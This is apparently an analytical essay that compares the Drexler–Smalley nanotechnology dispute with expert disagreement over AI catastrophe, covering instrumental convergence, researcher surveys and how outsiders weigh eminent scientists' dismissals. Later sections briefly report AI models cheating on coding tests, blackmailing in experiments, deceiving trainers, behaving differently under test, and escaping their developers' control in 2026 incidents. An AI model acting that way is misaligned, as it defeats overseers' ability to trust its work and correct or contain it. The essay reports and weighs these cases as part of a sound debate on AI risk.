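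As for reassurance, Smalley wrote about frightened pupils near Houston. According to Buntz, Ng told the Las Vegas event in August 2026 about a high-school student who had become depressed because ChatGPT wrote as well as she did. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the AI boom of the 2010s, said on the same stage that "Fear does not help people learn" and asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate.

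These are decent reasons to speak carefully, but they don't show that a danger is absent. Ng and Li promised less than Smalley, though. Both acknowledged that AI creates security risks, whereas Smalley told his readers that the monster would never exist. And Ng's student had a rather different worry, which was whether her own efforts still had a point.

### Did LeCun answer the reply?

The 2019 exchange preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* fits Yudkowsky's four-step model like this:

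1. Thesis: an AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself and gain power.
2. Critique: LeCun and Zador wrote that such drives come from evolution, and AI did not evolve.
3. Response: Olds and Russell replied that the drives can come from the goal, as with the coffee robot.
4. Counter-response: LeCun and Zador answered that designers would add safeguards and that attacking people would be a bad plan.

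LeCun's fourth step is much better than Smalley's. He stated Russell's argument correctly before he answered it, and wrote, "It's not that I don't understand it." He also attacked the argument directly, claiming that subgoals of this kind are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He again cited orangutans as evidence, but this evidence is thin. An orangutan that feeds mostly alone would gain little from ruling other orangutans, so its restraint doesn't show that a useful subgoal is a weak drive.

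Zador's answer was more mathematical. He wrote that 642 and −638 are a solution to the problem of finding two numbers that add up to 4, but not a natural or likely one. He thought killing people to get coffee was a similar solution. The comparison is good, but it depends on how the machine searches. A person would try 2 and 2 first, but a program that takes whatever scores highest won't favor natural answers unless somebody designs it to.

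The discussion then continued past four steps. LeCun suggested that if an AI became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objectives, people could build an equally clever AI to set them. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which a generator produces images and a discriminator judges whether they look real. Bengio, who had helped invent these networks, replied that discriminators tend to be biased. He added that training a generator against a fixed discriminator does not work, because the generator settles on a single kind of output.

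Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether enough reactions would be reliable, but neither named a specific reaction for the other to dispute. LeCun and Bengio named a particular technique, and anyone with a computer can check Bengio's claim about it.

Still, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* concludes that the exchange did not significantly change anyone's mind and that both sides were confused about a technical point. LeCun repeated his orangutan argument in a later interview with TIME, and a reader of that interview would not have learned that Russell had already replied to it. The replies had appeared in a Facebook thread, which one reader said they would never have come across if somebody had not copied it elsewhere. Drexler's 2001 rebuttal appeared on the website of a small institute and was similarly easy to miss.

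Etzioni deserves some credit too. After Dafoe and Russell criticised his survey, he published his list of canaries, the developments that would change his mind.

### What people use the comparison for

People compare nanotechnology with AI for opposite purposes. In 2025 Tomás B., who writes on the forum LessWrong, used the comparison to defend nanotechnology, complaining that many people consider it a sign of madness to believe Drexler's machines are physically possible. Tomás B. said the same people had made foolish claims about advanced AI five years earlier, using "the exact same idiotic intuitions" in both cases.

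This argument uses evidence from AI to draw a conclusion about nanotechnology. If "it sounds like science fiction" was a bad guide to what AI would do, it may also be a bad guide to assemblers. That is a reasonable warning about the intuition, but Tomás B. named nobody, so a reader can't check whether the same people made both mistakes. A proper test would compare AI forecasts made around 2020 by scientists who had rejected assemblers with those by scientists who had accepted them. It could not include Smalley, who died in 2005.

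Even a good result would show only that some sceptics had underestimated AI's capabilities. It would leave open whether they were wrong about catastrophe.

In 2023, the computational physicist who writes as titotal used nanotechnology's record to argue the other way. Yudkowsky had described a scenario in which a hostile AI kills everyone with "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines built from stiff carbon structures. After reviewing the research on such machines, titotal guessed that they were at least 60 years away at the current rate, if they were possible at all. titotal also cited two old forecasts. In 1995 Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for molecular manufacturing, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would come no later than 2010.

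Those forecasts count against the forecasters. Yudkowsky's was wrong by at least 16 years, and he is now one of the people who warn most loudly about AI. But forecasters have also expected AI to take longer than it did, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So the record is a reason to distrust confident dates, but not to expect AI to be late.

The technical part of titotal's case needs some updating. titotal fairly wrote in 2023 that placing one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard. The Ottawa group has since done it repeatedly on silicon, but not on diamond. A commenter also objected that today's rate of research was the wrong measure. The commenter asked what a million superintelligent systems could do in a few years, and guessed that they had about an even chance of producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory. titotal replied that laboratory experiments would hold the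 systems back, because people have to order the parts and prepare the samples, and an automated laboratory would take years to build.

This disagreement is more useful than the analogy because it is about a specific question, how far thinking can replace experiments. The history of mechanosynthesis supports titotal to some extent, since theorists spent years designing tools for building diamond that experimenters then could not use. But if titotal is right, that rules out only one scenario. Yudkowsky offered the nanomachines as a minimum example of what an AI might do, and Hinton's worm needs no new chemistry.

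The 2026 essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* is about hype more than danger. Its author studied nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s, started on Drexler's side, and reluctantly came to think that Smalley had a point. The essay distinguishes the public picture of a technology from the work behind it. The picture of tiny robots failed, but researchers went on to make quantum dots for television screens, the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and ever smaller computer chips. They could stop using the word "nanotechnology" without giving up these products.

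The author doubts AI could do this so easily. The chatbot is both AI's demonstration and its product, whereas nanotechnology's famous demonstration, IBM's name spelled in xenon atoms, had no market. Private investors have also put far more into AI than the roughly $45 billion the American government has spent on its nanotechnology initiative since 2001, and they may be less patient.

This is a sensible argument about investment but a weaker verdict on Smalley. The author credits him with showing that viscosity and random molecular motion keep tiny gears from working, but those points are much closer to Richard Jones's case than to the fingers objection. The author also suggests that sticky fingers explain why the IBM letters took 22 hours, but xenon was convenient because it hardly sticks to anything.

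The essay does not support the conclusion that AI is safe, and its author does not argue for it. Nanobots did no harm because they were never built. AI would be harmless for the same reason only if very capable systems were never built either, and the results of 2026 make that harder to believe.

### Eminent scientists on both sides

None of Drexler's seven co-authors in 2001 was a chemist of Smalley's standing, so an outsider judging only by reputation would have had little trouble choosing a side. Reputation doesn't settle the question for AI, because Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who also has a Nobel Prize, disagree with Yann LeCun, with whom they shared the 2018 Turing Award.

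*The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio's at 20 per cent. Even the lower end of Hinton's range is more than a thousand times LeCun's figure. The three men trained in the same field and know the same systems, so ignorance of machine learning can't explain the gap.

In Las Vegas, Hinton warned about loss of control. He said AI systems with "a lot of mobility" were already doing things people had not intended, and "unless we worry now, there could be problems". In the 2019 thread, Bengio also worried about people. He asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed, even if researchers learned to make AI safe. At the time, he thought very powerful machines were "not for tomorrow" and that it was reasonable to hope for a solution.

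In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, one sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. More warnings came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a longtime AI safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

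### How divided are researchers?

A few famous researchers may not represent the field, so several groups have surveyed larger numbers of researchers. The results depend heavily on the question asked.

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one version of the survey's main question, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future AI advances. Of the 2,778 researchers who took part, 1,321 answered this version. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

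About 20,000 researchers received invitations, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly 14 per cent took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused. He objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger. Other sceptics who dislike the questions may also decline to answer, which could bias the results.

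Even if everyone who did not take part thinks the risk is zero, about 7 per cent of those invited would still put it at 5 per cent or more. Under that extreme assumption, serious concern would be a minority view, but well over a thousand researchers would still hold it. The closest equivalent for assemblers is MIT Technology Review's 1999 report that few chemists saw any evidence for them, which is an impression rather than a count.

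Self-selection can also raise estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers to a similar question from people attending a discussion at Harvard. Their mean estimate before it began was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports a very different result. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent. Adding answers about "advanced AI" and human disempowerment brings the total for existential risk and related concerns to only about 10 per cent at most.

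Karanam takes this as a correction to the headlines, and it is one if they claim that most researchers are very worried about extinction. But respondents named only their biggest worry. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of mass unemployment could easily answer "jobs". The two surveys are therefore compatible. Many researchers seem to consider extinction a real danger but not their biggest worry.

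Karanam also found that the 3 per cent figure was about the same in universities and industry. If salaries from AI companies were what kept researchers from worrying, the industry figure should probably be lower.

These surveys are getting old for a field that changes this fast. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, whose results were still unpublished in October 2025. The most recent evidence is a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could want that because of jobs or cyberattacks, so the result does not give a new estimate of extinction risk. It does suggest that most AI researchers do not share LeCun's and Ng's views about what to do.

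### Do the sceptics know the argument?

Smalley probably had not read *Nanosystems* closely, and some people suspect AI sceptics of a similar neglect. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested the suspicion. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part, a response rate of about 10 per cent. Several of his statements match denials that LeCun, Ng or Etzioni have made:

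| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% |
| "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" | 27% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |

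AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The famous sceptics' views were evidently common in 2025, and LeCun's doubt about current methods was more common than the belief he opposes. But most respondents disagreed that the subject deserves no attention. Some must have agreed both that people exaggerate the risks and that researchers should be concerned about them, and these two views are consistent.

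Field then asked how well people knew certain terms. Only 21 per cent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, although it names the argument Russell had put to LeCun six years earlier. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. In his abstract, Field writes that only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but his table contradicts this. People who knew the safety terms were less likely to be sceptics. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

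Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. His data fit this but support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Also, about 9 per cent of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in which Field himself took part. These researchers had presumably chosen their jobs because they were already worried, and if they all knew the term, they would make up over two-fifths of the respondents who knew it.

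His own experiment also suggests that ignorance is not the main cause. Each participant read a short passage and then rated the statements again. Some read Russell on alignment, others read Bill Joy's essay, which had alarmed readers about nanotechnology in 2000, and a control group read an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed in any group. Five minutes of reading is not much, but if the sceptics had just never encountered the argument, one would expect reading it to have some effect.

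The worried respondents had gaps too, since they knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning methods than the others did. Drexler's supporters had a similar weakness when they calculated reactions on diamond that Moriarty's group could not carry out in the laboratory. In both disputes, each side could have learned something from the other.

None of this applies to LeCun, who explained instrumental convergence correctly in 2019 and rejected it anyway.

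### Is there a text to refute?

*Nanosystems* was the obvious place for Smalley to find the argument he opposed. He could have picked one of its calculations and explained what was wrong with it.

Critics of the case for AI catastrophe say they have no such book to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They answer *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard statement. The three founded the company Mechanize to automate work with AI, and they say their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world.

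Their complaint is partly fair. Russell's argument concerns machines that pursue a fixed objective. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces strange motives that nobody chose, and Bengio worries about reckless people as well as machines. A critic who refutes one of these arguments has not refuted the others, and may then be told that nobody serious believed the refuted version. Smalley had a little of the same trouble when he attacked the nanobots of *Engines of Creation* and Drexler replied by describing factories instead.

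Since there is no single text to answer, a critic can be excused for answering only one version of the argument, if they claim no more than that. But a critic who claims that the total risk is close to zero, as Ng does with his estimate of one in 10 million, has to answer every version that is at all plausible.

Barnett and colleagues treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book more carefully than Smalley treated Drexler. They quote its central claims at length and address them in turn. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans tastes, such as a love of ice cream, that nobody could have predicted from the pressure to reproduce. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution changes only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, while gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts every connection directly. They conclude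 that an AI's behaviour should follow its training much more closely than human behaviour follows natural selection. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where people think lending at interest is wrong, and where one can predict fairly well what the child will believe.

This is a good argument against the analogy with evolution, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, since developers may train for the wrong thing. One example they discuss is a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. If developers reward a model for passing tests and it learns to pass them by cheating, its behaviour follows the training closely but is still not what anyone wanted.

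Barnett and colleagues also say that the bad behaviour on record, such as blackmail in experiments, looks human rather than alien. A commenter replied that a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, so the motives don't have to be alien.

Their broadest objection is that the theory can't be tested, because its supporters make predictions only about future superintelligent machines. Another commenter answered that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who train a system, can't appear until the system is capable enough. The commenter added that when researchers do produce an example in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial. Both complaints seem partly right. If a theory fits everything we see from today's systems, those systems provide no evidence for it, but critics who reject every experiment as artificial also make the question impossible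 to test.

### Systems that people can test

Smalley and Drexler argued about a machine that did not exist, so nobody could test whether an assembler's fingers would stick. AI researchers are in a much better position, because they can give a system a task, offer it a way to misbehave and record what it does.

They have also learned from accidents. By August 2026, Buntz notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had published incident reports on advanced models that had occasionally escaped their control. The systems were mostly pursuing tasks that people had given them, and none was plotting to kill anyone, so the incidents fit Russell's coffee robot better than the alien motives that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. They also count against the idea that an AI without an evolved urge to dominate will stay where its owners put it.

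Tests on present systems can't show how systems with much greater capabilities will behave, especially if a system acts differently when it detects a test. But researchers can use them to check part of the sceptics' argument. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control only in some circumstances, and they expect people to find and fix the problems during that time. The escapes of 2026 look like the beginning of such a period, so laboratories can now measure whether each new model escapes less often than the one before.

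## How much should an outsider trust an eminent scientist's no?

The best-known answer is Clarke's law, which the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). It states that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is "very probably wrong". In the chapter reprinted online as *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), he joked that "elderly" means over thirty in physics and sometimes over forty in other fields. Smalley was 58 when he wrote that nobody would ever build Drexler's nanobots.

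Smalley had a similar rule, and Drexler ended his April 2003 letter by quoting it back at him. In the version Baum printed, scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and scientists who call it impossible are probably wrong. Drexler wanted readers to notice the second part, but the first part fits Drexler himself, who had once given 2015 as a rough date for molecular manufacturing.

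Another science-fiction writer, Isaac Asimov, added an exception to Clarke's rule. Futility Closet's *Rules of Thumb* (2012) quotes it. If the public rallies with "great fervor and emotion" to an idea that distinguished scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. A reader can therefore use the two rules to support either Smalley or Drexler, depending on how fervent the reader thinks Drexler's admirers were. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* sensibly treats Clarke's laws as guidelines.

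### Why famous mistakes prove little

Clarke supported his law with striking examples, but people remember them because the scientists were wrong. Writers don't usually mention correct dismissals, such as a physicist telling an inventor that a perpetual-motion machine won't work.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose eminent scientists call 1,000 ideas impossible and are right about 900 of them. Writers then retell half of the 100 mistakes, but only one in a hundred of the correct dismissals. A reader would see 50 mistakes and 9 correct dismissals, and might conclude that eminent scientists are wrong 85 per cent of the time, when in this example they are wrong 10 per cent of the time.

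Nobody seems to have systematically counted scientists' claims that something is impossible. This would be hard, because someone would have to collect the claims before knowing how they turned out, and scientists make many of them in conversation or private reviews. A claim that something will never happen also has no deadline, so the person counting could not say when to mark it correct.

The nearest thing to a fair sample covers only atomic energy. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, collected scientists' statements about using this energy from the four decades before fission was discovered in December 1938. They found eminent people on both sides, including 13 past or future Nobel laureates. Francis Aston thought in 1922 that releasing the energy might become humanity's greatest achievement. Albert Einstein called the effort fruitless in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in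 1936 that the goal seemed more remote as knowledge advanced. J. B. S. Haldane expected success, but only after people had travelled to the moon.

An outsider who had heard only Einstein or Bohr would have thought the experts were against the idea, when in fact they were divided.

### What Rutherford had examined

The most famous dismissal in that collection is Ernest Rutherford's. Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and was the world's leading nuclear physicist. On 11 September 1933, he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who expected power from atoms were talking "moonshine".

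Rutherford was discussing experiments in which his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium. A proton that hit a nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts, far more energy than it had carried. But only about one proton in 100 million hit. If each proton fired carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters would get back about a six-millionth of the energy they supplied. Rutherford was right that this method would never run a power station.

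The reports differ on how much further he went. In the version Badash and colleagues quote, he limited the claim to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes only the warning that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Newspaper readers may therefore have seen a much stronger dismissal than Rutherford gave.

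Leo Szilard, a physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he recalled that the answer came to him as he crossed a street. If a neutron could split a nucleus, and that nucleus released two neutrons, each of those could split another. After 80 rounds of doubling, there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons. Rutherford's arithmetic would no longer apply, because the reaction would produce its own neutrons and experimenters would not have to supply each particle.

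Stuart Russell retells this story in *Human Compatible* as a warning to people who are sure that human-level AI is impossible or very distant. He stresses that Szilard's idea came within a day of the speech. It may have taken longer, since the BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* notes that Szilard gave two versions of the story, and in one he thought about the problem for weeks.

By his own account, Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. Other physicists showed little enthusiasm, and one told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. On 21 December 1938, after five years of failure, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his secret patent on the chain reaction. That same month, two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could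 split uranium. Russell's example is a good reason not to be certain that a missing idea will stay missing, but it is little help in predicting how soon the idea will lead to a working machine.

Rutherford also changed his emphasis in a 1936 lecture, saying that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them with little energy. He had identified the discovery that would prove him wrong, so his dismissal was much better than the anecdote suggests.

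Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) describes an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford deliberately played it down to postpone a terrible weapon. A little evidence supports this. Around 1930, Rutherford told a senior defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, though Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether he meant this seriously. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford was trying to prevent harm, and outsiders who took his public no as a sincere forecast were misled.

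### Other dismissals, mistaken and sound

Shortly before the Wright brothers flew, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that practical flying machines were out of reach. He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. This rule correctly limits how far a builder can enlarge one design, but it doesn't show that a machine big enough for one person is too heavy to fly. Clarke says that other writers had already published the basic facts of aeronautics, and he blames Newcomb's mistake on a lack of courage. Newcomb may instead have drawn too broad a conclusion from a correct rule, as Smalley did when he ruled out every possible nanobot because one design had too many fingers.

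Robert Millikan, another Nobel laureate in physics, made a mistake closer to the AI dispute, because he dismissed a danger. In 1927 a bishop suggested, not quite seriously, that physicists and chemists stop work for ten years. Millikan worried about public support for science and attacked people who feared that someone might blow up the planet. He was convinced that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork" and that humans could do no "titanic physical damage".

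He did have measurements of atomic masses, which showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking apart. These elements make up less than 1 per cent of all matter. But Badash and colleagues point out that he ignored fusion, in which light elements release energy by joining. He also overlooked how much material 1 per cent of the earth's crust contains.

The critics of polywater had much better evidence. In the 1960s, the Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin condensed water in extremely narrow tubes and got a strangely dense liquid that many researchers took to be a new form of water. Turro explains in *Toward a general theory of pathological science* that the experimenters were careful and could repeat the result. But better purification tests showed that the liquid was ordinary water with impurities, and Deryagin admitted the mistake. The tests examined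 the liquid itself, so they could have shown that he was right.

Critics of cold fusion could also test the claim. In March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a metal electrode in a jar of heavy water. *Experiment as Rhetoric in the Cold Fusion Controversy* (Curfs, 1990) describes attempts by many laboratories to repeat the experiment, with mixed results. Texas A&M and Georgia Tech announced confirmations and withdrew them within weeks.

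The critics did not always behave well. At a meeting in Baltimore, a panel of physicists voted on whether cold fusion was real. Curfs argues that both sides used experiments mainly as tools of persuasion. That may describe how they argued, but the critics also had a strong physical test. Ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen that produced one watt of heat would release roughly a trillion neutrons a second, which a physicist with a detector could hardly miss. Turro thinks Pons and Fleischmann could have avoided much of their embarrassment by asking nuclear specialists about this.

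The critics of polywater and cold fusion denied that a particular experiment had produced a particular result. Showing that no method will ever achieve something is much harder, because it requires a rule that covers every method, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual motion. Smalley thought he had such a rule, but the ribosome is a counterexample. LeCun and Ng do not claim to have one for AI catastrophe, so their dismissals are forecasts.

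Turro also separates impossible ideas, which would break a basic law of science, from merely implausible ones. He lists buckminsterfullerene, the discovery that won Smalley a Nobel Prize, among the ideas that scientists once found completely implausible.

### Choosing between two experts

Most outsiders cannot check a reaction barrier or a proof about reward functions. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five sources of evidence they can use instead when choosing between two experts. The table applies these five sources to Smalley at the end of 2003 and to LeCun's claim that AI will not take over.

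| Source of evidence | Smalley | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments and replies | Did not defend the fingers objection against the ribosome, then raised a better one | Answered Russell in 2019, but later repeated his original argument |
| Agreement from other experts | Many chemists agreed, though few seem to have studied the proposal | Experts are divided |
| Credentials and other experts' ratings | Nobel Prize for related work | Turing Award, shared with two people who disagree with him |
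| Interests and biases | Nanotube company and federal funding | His own AI company |
| Track record | Right about buckyballs, but little record on molecular machines | Admitted that language models had surprised him |

A layperson can compare how two experts argue without following all the science. If one expert keeps answering the other's points and the other does not, Goldman takes this as a sign that the first has greater expertise, though he warns that a quick, polished answer may only show debating skill. By this test, Drexler did better on the fingers objection. But his silence about Smalley's "very, very short list" of reliable reactions isn't evidence either way, because the magazine had already given Smalley the last word.

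The number of experts who agree matters only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows that if a follower would agree with a leader just as readily when the leader is wrong, the follower's agreement adds no evidence. A hundred chemists who doubted assemblers because they had read Smalley's article would therefore count as little more than one. Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty count for much more, because they thought Smalley had made serious mistakes and still doubted Drexler's larger programme, so they clearly weren't copying him. People who worry about AI only because Geoffrey Hinton does likewise add little to the evidence of his opinion.

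Interests can strongly affect researchers' conclusions. Goldman cites a study of reports on cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Neither Smalley nor Drexler was disinterested, so this doesn't help a reader choose between them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be easy for anyone to check later. An ordinary person can't calculate the date of an eclipse but can see whether one happens on the predicted day. The fingers objection can now be checked this way, because experimenters have released carbon where they wanted it. LeCun's forecast about catastrophe can't be checked in time, so an outsider has to judge him by his narrower forecasts.

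*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 philosophy paper, argues that assessing the experts will not reliably give laypeople a better-justified opinion. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* goes further, arguing that under uncertainty, experts do not judge significantly better than novices, or even than chance. This worry seems fair for forecasts of distant technology, but it is less convincing for Rutherford's statement about protons, which rested on measurements. It applies equally to experts who predict that a machine will work.

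The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests relying on arguments wherever possible. Its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* says that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that a speaker's reputation should matter much less once someone understands the speaker's reasons. This is good advice for the fingers objection, which is short enough for a layperson to check. It is less useful when the argument depends on a technical judgement that the layperson can't assess, such as how many reactions would be reliable.

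### How far should one dismissal move a probability?

Probability theory can show what makes one expert's no worth more than another's. Let *p* be the probability an outsider gives a claim before hearing the expert. Let *a* be the chance that the expert would dismiss the claim if it were true, and *b* the chance if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the dismissal is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

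Suppose the outsider initially thinks a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true. If the expert dismisses half of the true claims of this kind and 90 per cent of the false ones, the claim's probability after a dismissal is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.72), or about 12 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the table varies only the chance that the expert dismisses a true claim.

| Kind of critic | Dismisses a true claim | Dismisses a false claim | Probability afterwards |
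|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects nearly anything strange | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Relies on general experience | 50% | 90% | about 12% |
| Has studied this claim carefully | 10% | 90% | about 3% |

All three critics might say "impossible" with equal confidence. The difference is whether they would have noticed if they were wrong.

A second critic like the one in the middle row would lower the probability from 12 to about 7 per cent if they had reached the same opinion independently, but would not change it if they had copied the first critic.

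Smalley's fingers objection belongs near the top row. A machine with a separate arm for every atom would fail whether or not Drexler's design worked, so its failure is almost no evidence about his design. Smalley's long experience of chemistry deserves somewhat more weight, perhaps that of the middle row. The critics who looked for neutrons from cold fusion belong near the bottom row. Moriarty does too, at least on the question of whether the methods available around 2010 would work on diamond, because he tried them.

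An outsider should trust LeCun's dismissal more on what current models can do than on what far more capable systems might do. He knows a great deal about how neural networks learn, and he would probably notice if a present system worked very differently from what he expected. But if he is wrong about far more capable systems, he could have observed little by 2026 that would have revealed the mistake.

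### After the objection fails

Refuting an objection to a claim does not show that the claim is true. If Smalley's argument led an outsider to lower their confidence that molecular assemblers are possible from 20 to 12 per cent, and they then learned that the argument was worthless, they should go back to 20 per cent, not up to 50. Likewise, someone who rejects LeCun's argument about orangutans still needs a reason to think that an AI would seek power.

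Drexler hinted at a stronger conclusion in his April 2003 letter, writing that Smalley's reliance on a straw man might make people wonder whether anyone had "identified a valid criticism of my work". Smalley's failure to find a better objection is very weak evidence that none exists, because he probably had not read *Nanosystems* closely. The suspicion would be reasonable if he had searched the proposal thoroughly. Jones and Moriarty later raised more serious problems.

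### When a small chance is enough

Even a sound dismissal may leave a danger worth acting on. In early 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. He asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to speak to Enrico Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard asked what he meant, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if "we may die of it".

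*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells this exchange as part of its case about AI. The use is fair because Fermi and Rabi disagreed about how to respond to the probability, not about its size. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, which for Fermi meant playing down the possibility and for Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

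Suppose a careful expert has persuaded an outsider that the chance of a catastrophe is only 3 per cent. A precaution that cuts the risk by a third lowers it to 2 per cent. On average, that one-point reduction prevents as much harm as stopping, with certainty, a disaster one-hundredth the size. If the catastrophe could kill everyone, even an expensive precaution could be worthwhile.

This reasoning has limits, since anyone can imagine a catastrophe and refuse to call its probability zero. In 1922 Aston mentioned that an experiment might detonate all the water on earth, but dismissed the possibility as too remote to take seriously. Rutherford gave a friend a good reason not to worry about runaway atomic disintegration: if it were feasible, it should have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". Something like the experiment had already happened many times in nature, whereas AI systems more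 capable than people have no such track record.

The precaution also has to work. Szilard's plan for secrecy failed within weeks, when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its own results. His other response, an experiment, was more successful. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium and asked Columbia for permission to do the work. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn found in an afternoon that splitting uranium released neutrons.
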